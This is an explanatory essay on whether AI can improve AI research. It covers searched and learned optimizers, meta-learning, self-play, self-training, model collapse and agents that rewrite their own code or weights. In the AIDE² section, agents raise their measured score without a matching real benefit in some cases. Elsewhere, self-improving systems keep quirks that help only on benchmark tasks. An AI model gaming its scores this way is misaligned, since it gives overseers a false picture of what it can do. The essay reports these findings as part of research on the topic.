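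In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a new optimizer by mutating short programs and testing them on small training jobs. Programs that did well on small jobs often did not do as well on larger ones, so the researchers added more rounds of selection and simplification and arrived at an optimizer called Lion.

Lion stores only the running average of the gradients, so it needs less memory than Adam. It uses only the sign of that average, so if the average is 0.3 for one weight and 0.0003 for another, Lion moves both by the same amount. In tests on language models it did as well as Adam or better, with larger gains when each training step used more examples. In other cases the improvement was small or too uncertain to count. Google used Lion in the system that predicts which search advertisements people will click on, so at least one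 automated discovery has proved useful in a large commercial product.

According to *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), a single run of the search that found Lion evaluated 30,000 functions, even though it started from optimizers that people had designed. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a more recent search that also arrived at sign-based updates, this time mixed with parts of Adam, which makes it less likely that Lion was a fluke. But this search tested each optimizer on runs of only 500 steps, and the quick reaction to recent gradients that it favored may suit short runs better than long ones.

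Lion's most successful recent rival is Muon, the human-designed optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun. Adam and Lion treat each weight separately, while Muon treats all the weights in a layer together, as a grid of numbers, and evens out the update so that a few strong patterns don't dominate. Like Lion, Muon came out of small experiments, but it also worked for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

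In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared about ten optimizers after carefully tuning each. Lion performed about as well as AdamW. The fastest optimizers, including Muon, were designed by people, but their speedup over AdamW shrank from about 1.4-fold on models with 100 million weights to 1.1-fold on models with 1.2 billion. At the default rate of threefold a year, a 1.1-fold gain equals about a month of progress. By that standard, neither human nor automated design has improved much on Adam, at least for models of this size.

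### Optimizers that are neural networks

Lion is a formula that a person can read. A learned optimizer is itself a trained neural network, and producing one involves two levels of training. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, write the problem as a pair of equations, which come to roughly this:

inner level: new model weights = old model weights + *g*(gradients; *λ*)

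outer level: choose *λ* to minimise *L*₁(*λ*) + *L*₂(*λ*) + … + *L*ₘ(*λ*)

The function *g* is the learned optimizer, and *λ* is its weights. At the inner level, the optimizer trains an ordinary model on one task for thousands of steps. *L*₁(*λ*) is the model's final loss on the first task, *L*₂(*λ*) the final loss on the second, and so on. At the outer level, the computer adjusts *λ* to lower the sum of these losses. The method takes so much compute because each small improvement to the optimizer requires complete training runs of other models.

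*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest known attempt. The researchers adjusted *λ* by making small random changes to it, training models with the altered versions and moving *λ* towards the versions that gave lower losses. A program generated the tasks by combining types of network, datasets and settings, and some tasks involved training other learned optimizers. The work used between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks, or 4,000 TPU-months in total.

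VeLO computes how far to move every weight at every training step, so the network that runs on each weight must be tiny. That network has two layers of four units each, and a fairly large network sets its parameters for each block of weights. VeLO also takes as input how much of the training run remains. It learned on its own to start with small steps, enlarge them, and shrink them again towards the end, as human experts do.

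With no tuning, VeLO trained models more than four times as fast as Adam on about half of a set of 83 small tasks, measured in training steps, and more than 16 times as fast on 14% of them. If a fourfold speed-up had held for AI training in general, it would have been worth about 15 months of progress at threefold a year. It would also soon have saved the 4,000 TPU-months of compute used to train VeLO. A fourfold speed-up saves three quarters of a run's compute, so developers would have broken even after using VeLO on runs that would otherwise have taken about 5,300 TPU-months in total.

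But Metz and colleagues had tuned only one of Adam's settings, the step size, for that comparison. They also set a much stronger baseline by trying 1,000 combinations of settings for a variant of Adam on each task. VeLO still beat that baseline on more than 85% of the tasks with a single attempt, although the tasks resembled those VeLO had trained on and none took more than an hour on one chip.

The researchers reported several cases where VeLO failed. On image models with up to a few hundred million weights, it matched a version of Adam that people had tuned by hand for over a year, but it fell behind beyond about 500 million. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned human-designed optimizer, even though VeLO used four times as many examples at each step. It also had trouble with runs of more than 200,000 steps. When the researchers used VeLO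 with one common method for teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk, the robot learned only to stand still.

VeLO was trained on few tasks even 5% as large as a model with 500 million weights, so these failures may reflect its training more than a weakness of learned optimizers in general. Training on larger tasks could help, but the outer level needs so many inner runs that this soon requires too much compute.

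Rezk and colleagues then tested VeLO on four standard tasks from an independent benchmark: classifying photographs, reconstructing medical scans, predicting molecular properties and predicting ad clicks. They ran five human-designed optimizers with default settings and measured how long each took to reach a target.

Adam reached all four targets for fitting the training data within the time allowed, while VeLO reached only one. On targets for new data, which matter more to users, VeLO reached three of the four, its best rival reached two, and Adam reached one. This may be partly because VeLO takes longer per step and so completed fewer steps in the time available. Stopping early can prevent a network from fitting its training examples too closely.

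Rezk and colleagues also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, since users have to specify the number of training steps in advance. When they set this number 25% lower, VeLO reached the training target for advertisements, which it had missed before, but missed the target for molecules, which it had previously reached.

These results are good grounds for rejecting a general fourfold speed-up, but they make VeLO look worse than the underlying numbers do. After equal numbers of steps on the advertising job, VeLO's training loss was 0.1229 and Adam's was 0.1225. The gap is only 0.3%, but the benchmark counts VeLO's result as a failure and Adam's as a success. Four jobs are also a small sample, and none of them involved training a language model.

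Researchers have since developed learned optimizers that take far less compute to train. In 2025 Abhinav Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo in 24 GPU-hours and reported that it beat tuned human-designed optimizers on a range of tasks unlike the ones it had trained on. An optimizer that takes so little compute to train can be worthwhile even if it saves only a little compute when used. It still has to work on the largest models, though, and the developers of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 relied on the human-designed optimizers AdamW and Muon.

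## Were learning to learn and self-training rivals of scaling or part of it?

A learned optimizer changes how a model learns. Another kind of meta-learning keeps an ordinary optimizer and looks for starting weights that let a model learn a new task from a few examples. In the late 2010s many researchers hoped that this "few-shot learning" would let neural networks do without huge datasets. Self-play and training on a model's own answers seemed to offer a similar benefit, because a model that makes its own data needs less from people. According to the absorption view, developers made these methods part of training large models. That is true of some of the methods, but hardly of few-shot meta-learning.

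### Few-shot meta-learning

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known method, MAML. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a copy of the model starts from shared weights *θ* and takes one or more small training steps on a single task:

*θ*ᵢ′ = *θ* − *α* × gradient of *L*ᵢ(*θ*)

Here *L*ᵢ is the loss on task *i*, and *α* is the step size. The outer loop tests each adapted copy on new examples from its task, then moves the shared starting point to lower the total of those losses:

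*θ* ← *θ* − *β* × gradient of [*L*₁(*θ*₁′) + *L*₂(*θ*₂′) + …]

MAML therefore optimizes the starting point for how well the model does after adapting, even if it does badly beforehand. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 2)² on one task and 4(*w* − 10)² on another. Ordinary training on both tasks gives *w* = 8.4, near the second task's ideal value of 10, because the same error produces four times the loss on that task. With *α* = 0.1, MAML gives 3.6, because one step closes 80% of the distance to the ideal value on the second task but only 20% on the first. After that step, the two losses add up to 8.2 from MAML's starting point and 26.6 from the ordinary one.

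The usual test was mini-ImageNet, in which a model sees one or five labelled pictures from each of five unfamiliar classes and then sorts new pictures into those classes. MAML got 48.7% right with one picture per class and 63.1% with five, compared with 20% for guessing.

The obvious alternative was to train a network normally on all the familiar classes, freeze it, and fit only a new final layer to the handful of new pictures. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that earlier researchers had lowered this method's scores by skipping the standard practice of cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images. Adding that step raised its score with five pictures from 54.5% to 62.5%, compared with 62.7% for MAML. With one picture, MAML still led by 46.5% to 42.1%. But when the new classes were bird species, quite unlike the training images,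 the ordinary method scored 65.6% and MAML 51.3%. MAML did much better on the birds when it took 100 adaptation steps instead of a few.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, reached 79.6% accuracy with five pictures by fitting a simple linear classifier to an ordinary network's output. The best meta-learning method with the same type of network reached 78.6%. With one picture, the meta-learning method led slightly, 62.6% to 62.0%, but Tian and colleagues overtook it by adding a second round of training in which a new network imitated the first. MAML scored far lower than any of these, but it used a much smaller network.

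The ordinary method did so well partly because MAML's inner loop contributed little. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) reports that removing the loop from every layer except the last left results on standard tests unchanged. MAML had worked mainly by learning features useful for many tasks, and ordinary training learns those too.

Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, defended MAML by comparing it more fairly with ordinary pre-training, using the same network for both and training both until they stopped improving. Over 21 benchmarks, pre-training did better on average when the tasks were similar, and MAML did better when they were diverse. Both average differences were under 0.2 standard deviations, which statisticians consider small, so MAML was competitive but gained little from its extra computation.

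### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, to predict the next word of ordinary text. They found that it had the ability MAML was meant to produce, though nobody had trained it for that. A user could put 10 to 100 examples of a task in the prompt, and GPT-3 would carry on the pattern with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. On the TriviaQA quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many.

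Brown and colleagues described in-context learning as the inner loop of meta-learning, with pre-training as the outer loop. Many passages on the web begin in a way that shows how they continue, such as a list of English words with their French translations. A model that picks up the pattern predicts the rest better, so training strengthens that skill. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives evidence that small Transformers trained on simple prediction problems learn to do something very close to gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. It is less clear that large language models work this way.

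Across 42 benchmarks, examples raised the scores of larger versions of GPT-3 more than those of smaller ones. The full model always added two-digit numbers correctly, while a version with 13 billion weights was right about half the time.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from its prompt or recognising ones it had learned in training. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues found that giving the examples in the prompt random labels barely lowered the scores of many models, which suggests the models were recognising tasks. A year later Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google reversed the labels, so that positive film reviews were marked negative. Small models mostly kept giving the usual labels, but the largest gave the reversed ones, so they were learning at least something from the prompt.

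This history supports the lag view more than the absorption view. Leading models can learn from a few examples, which was the goal of few-shot meta-learning, but developers got that ability by scaling models, without using MAML.

### Self-play

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, is the clearest success of any self-improving method. It is a neural network that looks at a Go board and estimates the probability that each move is best, along with the likely winner. Before each move, a search program uses those estimates to explore 1,600 continuations, and the move it settles on is usually better than the network's first guess. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

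loss = (*z* − *v*)² − (*π*₁ log *p*₁ + *π*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

where *z* is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), *v* is the result the network predicted, each *p* is the probability it gave a move, and each *π* is the share of the search spent on that move. The network thus learns to reach the search's conclusions without searching. In the next game, the search starts from a better network and finds better moves still.

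Google DeepMind (2017) started AlphaGo Zero from random play, and it went on to win 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives the older program an Elo rating of 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games. Without search, the fully trained network was rated only 3,055.

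The self-play loop worked because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly and score a game with very little computation. Even games played at random gave the program something to learn from, because one side still won. The opponent also always improved at the same rate as the player.

AlphaGo Zero's progress still slowed. DeepMind's timeline shows it passing the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol on about day 3 and matching a later version, rated 4,858, on day 21. It gained about 62 Elo points a day between those dates, but only 17 a day from then until day 40. AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), used nearly the same method for three games. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading program, after four hours of training and improved little afterwards. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won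 28 games and drew the rest. Chess between very strong players usually ends in a draw, so there may not have been much left to gain.

Self-play was a way of using scale, as Sutton's bitter lesson would predict. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* quotes David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero project, as saying the program showed that "algorithms matter much more" than data and computation. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but OpenAI estimated in 2018 that it had used about 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012.

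Self-play did not carry over to language for years. No rule determines who has won a conversation or whether an essay is good, and if two language models judge each other instead, they can agree on nonsense. A network with random weights wins half its games of Go against itself, but it will practically never write a correct proof, so there is nothing to reward. Developers therefore needed models that had already learned a great deal from human text.

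### Training on a model's own answers

Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford published an early version of self-training for language models, *STaR*, in 2022. It needs a set of questions with known answers and works like this:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. A program keeps the attempts that reached the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program reveals the answer and has the model try to write reasoning that leads to it.
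4. The researchers train the original model on all the reasoning that passed, and repeat the process with the result.

The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, it scored 60.0% after training on the answers alone and 72.5% after STaR. GPT-3, which was about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after training on the answers. Self-training therefore raised GPT-J's score on that test about as much as a 30-fold increase in size did. On school mathematics problems, though, STaR only raised GPT-J's score from 5.8% to 10.7%. It also failed with the older GPT-2, which got too few answers right for the process to start. This failure is good evidence for the milder version of the threshold view, in which each method has its own threshold.

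Such loops level off partly because a model produces the most examples for problems it can already solve. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how easy problems fill the training set while hard ones never enter it because the model fails to solve them. The answer check can also let through bad reasoning, since a random guess on a five-option question is right a fifth of the time.

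*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta, trained a model without known answers. A version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights wrote new prompts and several answers to each, then graded the answers out of five. The researchers trained it to prefer its highest-graded answers to its lowest. An AI judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time at the start, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its grades also agreed slightly more often with human rankings, so its training signal improved a little too. But its average answer more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. The researchers stopped after the second round, so the experiment does not show where the gains would have ended.

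Zixiang Chen and colleagues at UCLA found a clearer limit with *SPIN* (2024). In each round, they trained a model to favour human-written answers over those of its own previous version. Its average score on a set of benchmarks started at 58.1 and rose by 2.7 points in the first round, then by 1.3, 0.9 and 0.2 in the next three. The method gets more out of human examples, but it cannot improve the model further once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the human ones. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey, notes that SPIN provably converges on the human data.

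### Model collapse

Without human data or a check on the answers, self-training can make a model worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

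This is called model collapse, and rare information is lost first. If a fact appears in one sentence out of 10,000 and a perfectly accurate model writes 10,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them will contain it. The fact will then be missing from the next model's training data, and no later model can recover it.

Critics replied that developers don't throw away their old data. Shumailov's own team found that keeping 10% of the original text in each round prevented most of the damage. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens in linear regression, a simple kind of statistical prediction, if *e* is the error from training once on real data. After *n* rounds in which new data replaces the old, the error is *n* × *e*. If the data accumulates instead, the error is at most

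*e* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds 1.65*e*. After ten rounds, that is 1.55*e* instead of 10*e*.

Large language models are much more complicated, but the researchers saw the same pattern in small ones. The result rules out only runaway decline. A model can improve from its own output only if something adds information, such as a program that discards wrong answers.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

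The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far such a check could take a model. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek gave it problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a program could check, and no examples of how to solve them. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions, and the program gave each one a reward. Training then made each solution more or less likely according to its advantage:

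advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or to 77.9% according to DeepSeek's later account in *Nature*. The model began to write much longer solutions and to go back and check its steps. Its solutions also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek used some human-edited examples when training the main release, R1.

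The formula shows why the pretrained model mattered. If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all earn the same reward, none has an advantage, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but the chance falls below 2% if it solves the problem only 0.1% of the time. DeepSeek reported that its early experiments with much smaller models gave no meaningful improvement on AIME. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was trained instead on solutions written by the much larger R1.

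The training for R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of what DeepSeek had used for the underlying model. Ho cites a gain for early reasoning models equivalent to ten times the pre-training compute, which would equal about 25 months of progress at threefold a year. The gain applies only to subjects with checkable answers, and people chose the problems, wrote the checks and designed the training method. Still, it is much larger than the gain from any searched architecture or learned optimizer, and in these subjects self-training clearly passes the contribution test.

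It is unclear how much of the gain was new ability. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but given enough attempts, often hundreds, the original models solved more problems. That suggests the training mostly made models more likely to use solutions they could already find, which *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) calls "sharpening". Researchers at Nvidia soon replied that much longer training enabled a model to solve some problems that the original model never solved.

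Developers have since scaled this training too. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. The view that self-training became part of scaling fits this case well, because the model supplies its own examples, the method depends on a large pretrained model, and developers put more compute into it as they do with other training.

### Models that write their own problems

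People still had to write the problems for R1-Zero. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had the model write those as well. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two, and the computer can check its answer. The reward for proposing a problem is 1 minus the fraction of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all of them succeed or all fail. For example, the reward for a problem solved in two out of eight attempts would be 0.75.

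Trained without human-written problems, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined score for coding and mathematics. The best comparable model trained on human-chosen problems scored 48.6. Learning to write better problems contributed little to this kind of gain. Another Qwen model, which scored 39.8 before training, reached 46.8 when trained to both write and solve problems and 45.4 when trained only to solve them. In Sunehag's terms, that 1.4-point difference is the closest of these results to a recursive gain.

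*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did without the computer check. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the answers agree, and the Solver trains on the majority answer as if it were correct. The paper reported a gain of 6.5 points in mathematics for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights.

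In *Questioning the Questions* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues then ran R-Zero for ten rounds and compared it with their own version, R-Quest. The table also includes *MM-Zero* (2026), a similar system for problems with pictures. Only the scores in the first two rows are comparable with each other.

| System | Starting score | Best score | Round of best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
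| R-Zero | 46.2 | 49.1 | 3 of 10 | 34.6 |
| R-Quest | 46.2 | 51.9 | 10 of 10 | 51.9 |
| MM-Zero | 50.7 | 56.6 | 5 of 5 | 56.6 |

R-Zero collapsed largely because its questions got worse. In the first round 76.5% of them were valid, but by the fifth only 39.5% were, and many of the rest lacked necessary information or contradicted themselves. R-Zero's filter made this worse because it kept questions on which the Solver's answers partly disagreed, which happens with meaningless questions as well as hard ones. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed the filter in round five were valid. The Challenger also kept rewording the same few exercises, and three types made up 59.5% of a sample.

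To test whether the bad questions were to blame, Li and colleagues trained two copies of the original model on 1,273 questions each. The sets were identical except that a stronger model had repaired the 507 invalid questions in one. The copy trained on the repaired set scored 49.9, and the other scored 46.5.

R-Quest teaches the Solver to reject invalid questions before the rounds begin, and uses a frozen copy of the original model to look for repeats. This prevented the collapse, but R-Quest reached 51.6 within five rounds and gained only 0.3 points over the next five. It also relied on a far stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the labels that taught the Solver to spot invalid questions.

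Other systems show the same early gains. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to search for information, peaked after about 50 training steps, and further rounds added little or nothing. MM-Zero was still improving when its researchers stopped, but they ran only five rounds.

The choice of model may inflate some of these results. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 points by training it with random rewards, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Absolute Zero improved a Llama model by only 3.2 points.

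Larger models also gained more from self-play. Absolute Zero added 5.7 points to a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, about 10 to the 7-billion one and 13.2 to a 14-billion one. On problems like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps while the other two kept improving. After self-play, the smallest model scored 40.7, slightly above the largest model's 40.1 before self-play. This is weak evidence that self-play can substitute for scaling, because the largest model had not yet been trained to reason through problems. With self-play, the largest model reached 53.3.

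## Do gains build up when an agent rewrites its own code?

Self-training changes a model's weights, while other systems keep the weights fixed and have the model rewrite its scaffold. Because a scaffold is ordinary software, an agent that can program can edit its own. Lenat attempted something similar with EURISKO, but in modern systems a language model proposes the changes.

Researchers nearly always measure how well an agent that rewrites its own code does its tasks. Only a few have tested for a recursive gain in Sunehag's sense, where the new version needs less work to make the next comparable improvement.

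### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a team that included Clune, built the best-known system of this kind and described it in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Unlike the original Gödel machine, it tests its changes instead of proving that they will help. It started with a single agent, which had Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its model and only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round of the SWE-bench run went like this:

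1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent adds that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new version on 10 coding tasks. If the version can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more, and the most promising versions attempt a further 140.

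The chance of picking a parent is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(10 × (0.5 − score))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a selection weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. A childless agent that scores 20% gets 0.047, so the program still picks it about half as often as the 50% agent with four children. Keeping weak versions is useful because a change that lowers the score can make a better one possible later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always edited the latest working version, the best score was only 23.0%.

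With the archive, 80 rounds raised the score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, in which agents fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents made sensible engineering changes, such as giving themselves the ability to view part of a file, replace one passage instead of the whole file, and make several attempts and choose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

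### Better scaffolds or better models?

The starting scaffold was deliberately bare, which left a lot of room for improvement. People had already written a scaffold, OpenHands, that scored 51.0% with the same model on the same 200 tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore did about as well as good human engineers, but no better.

In May 2025, a week before the Darwin Gödel Machine paper appeared, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and reported a score of 72.7% on the full benchmark, using little more than a command line and a file editor. It had earlier reported 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a similarly simple scaffold, so the new model added about 24 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points, but most of that gain made up for a poor start, and its final score was more than 20 points below Claude Sonnet 4's. Training a new model costs far more than the $22,000 spent on the Darwin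 Gödel Machine, so this comparison favours new models on results but doesn't measure value for money.

### Speeding up the training of the next model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in the same month, improves other programs rather than its own scaffold. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, the user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a way to score solutions.

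AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs and improves it in a loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model "mutates" some of the better programs and an evaluator scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only the top-ranked correct programs go back in, and that the selection rules preserve some variety so that one early success doesn't take over the collection.

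Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up one of the kernels used to train its Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. The kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. That saving is worth about three days of progress at the default rate. AlphaEvolve would have to find a saving of that size every week to add nearly half a year of progress each year.

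AlphaEvolve forms a partial feedback loop, since it runs on Gemini and helped to train later versions of it. But training a model 1% faster does not make the model any better at finding faster kernels. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each cycle took months. The labour saved may matter more, because AlphaEvolve did in days what had taken specialists weeks.

People still have to define success. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before AlphaEvolve gave them valid solutions. Of the 45 self-improving systems that *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed, 69% also relied on automatic scoring, for example with a test suite or an answer key.

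### Do later rounds add less?

ELITE, a system from late 2026, doesn't score its new versions while it is improving (Ren, Rong and colleagues, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, 2026). In each round, the agent reads its own code, proposes seven changes and makes each one in a separate copy of itself. It then compares the copies and writes one new version that combines the changes that work well together. The program checks that this version runs properly but doesn't test it on benchmark tasks.

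ELITE raised an unchanged DeepSeek model's average score over three runs from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Each run took about five hours and cost about $8. When the researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same model and starting scaffold, it reached 86.7% but took 43 hours and cost $45.

On tasks outside the 60, ELITE's score rose by 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's fell by about a point on each. A likely reason is that the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses versions by their scores on the 60 tasks, so it also keeps quirks that happen to help only on those tasks.

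ELITE's large improvement without feedback on its performance is surprising. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) reports the opposite for skills, the written instructions that an agent follows. When models rewrote expert-written skills without feedback, the average pass rate on one benchmark fell by 7.1 points after one round and by 14.6 after thirty. ELITE's basic checks may explain the difference, since without them its final score averaged 59.4%, slightly below its starting score.

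In the one DeepSeek run that the researchers analysed in detail, most of ELITE's gain came from the first update, which took the agent from 36 solved tasks to 49 and fixed more than half of its failures. The next four updates together solved only three of the remaining 11 tasks, and two of those updates made the agent worse. The lag view predicts this pattern. But the gains came later when the researchers started from a better scaffold, mini-swe-agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The score rose from 71.7% to only 73.3% after the first update, then to 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. A bare scaffold probably has a few obvious faults, and fixing them makes the first update look unusually good.

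Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), at the company Weco AI, ran a longer experiment in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. In their system, AIDE², an outer agent improves a research agent by rewriting its code. The research agent does tasks such as training a small model or finding a faster method for a scheduling puzzle. Each new version gets a fixed budget for each task, so it can't win simply by using more resources. The system scores the version's solutions on data the version has not seen, and keeps the version if it beats the best one so far.

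AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and tried 99 rewrites. It kept seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. One of the kept versions began switching between five strategies instead of always refining the leading solution. It also replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which made the prompts up to about 50 times shorter and allowed more attempts on the same budget.

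The number of kept rewrites is weak evidence that gains build up. In a series of 100 random numbers, about four after the first set a new record, on average, even though nothing is improving. The three full runs of AIDE² kept seven, two and four rewrites, also about four on average. The tests on four outside benchmarks are better evidence. The final agent beat the starting agent on all four and matched or beat Weco's agent, including on a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the run. But the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere.

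AIDE² also seems to have avoided Lenat's problem with H59, the rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries. On a separate set of chip-programming tasks, the agent raised its measured score without a matching real benefit in 32% of cases, down from 55%. The researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the drop.

### Editing weights directly

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model change its own weights rather than its scaffold. They gave a Qwen model with 27 billion weights a way to read them, change them with short programs, and compare its answers with and without each change. They blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out the changes by reasoning. They call this self-rewriting.

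Over eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew the rest. Each submitted edit did better than the one before, and the third raised accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. That edit changed one setting by the same amount throughout the network, and fewer answers then ran past the length limit.

Every session started from the original weights, with the original model doing the editing, so the edits never built on each other and the rising results are not evidence of accumulation. Three separate attempts would come out in rising order by chance one time in six. The experiment shows that a model can find a useful change to its own weights, but it does not test whether the changed model would be better at finding the next one.

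Model size made a large difference. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion one broke itself and then withdrew its changes, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The smaller models added random noise to their weights, while the largest measured the differences between its finished and unfinished answers. This supports the threshold view, although the evidence comes from one family of models and very few sessions.

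The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) did carry changes forward. It worked in an environment by day and edited itself at night. The 27-billion-weight version kept one edit for several nights and rejected the others, while smaller versions again kept none. The gain from that edit lasted, but one edit isn't enough to tell whether gains accumulate.

### Is an improved agent a better improver?

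The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that gains build up. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing, even as its descendants improved. It reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% when improved agents edited themselves. Of the new versions that improved agents produced, 51.3% could still edit code, compared with 32.5% of those the original agent produced.

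So the improved agents do seem to have been better editors. But the SWE-bench comparison used one run of each version, and the full system cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor. A fair test would have given both the same budget.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the question more directly. During the eight-day run, Weco's human-designed agent had proposed all the rewrites, so the improved agents had never worked on themselves. The researchers then tried to improve the version from step 47 further, using that version to propose the rewrites in three runs and Weco's agent in three others. They call this the "ignition test", because gains could compound only if the improved agent were better than Weco's at making improvements.

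After 50 steps, the average scores were 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with Weco's, so the machine-made agent was not obviously worse than one that people had worked on for two years. The improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps and Weco's in about 40. The researchers consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and they say that settling it would cost too much.

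An agent that codes well may not produce good descendants, so some systems try to select agents that do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved one more task out of 60 than the Darwin Gödel Machine (88.3% against 86.7%), but took about a third of the time.

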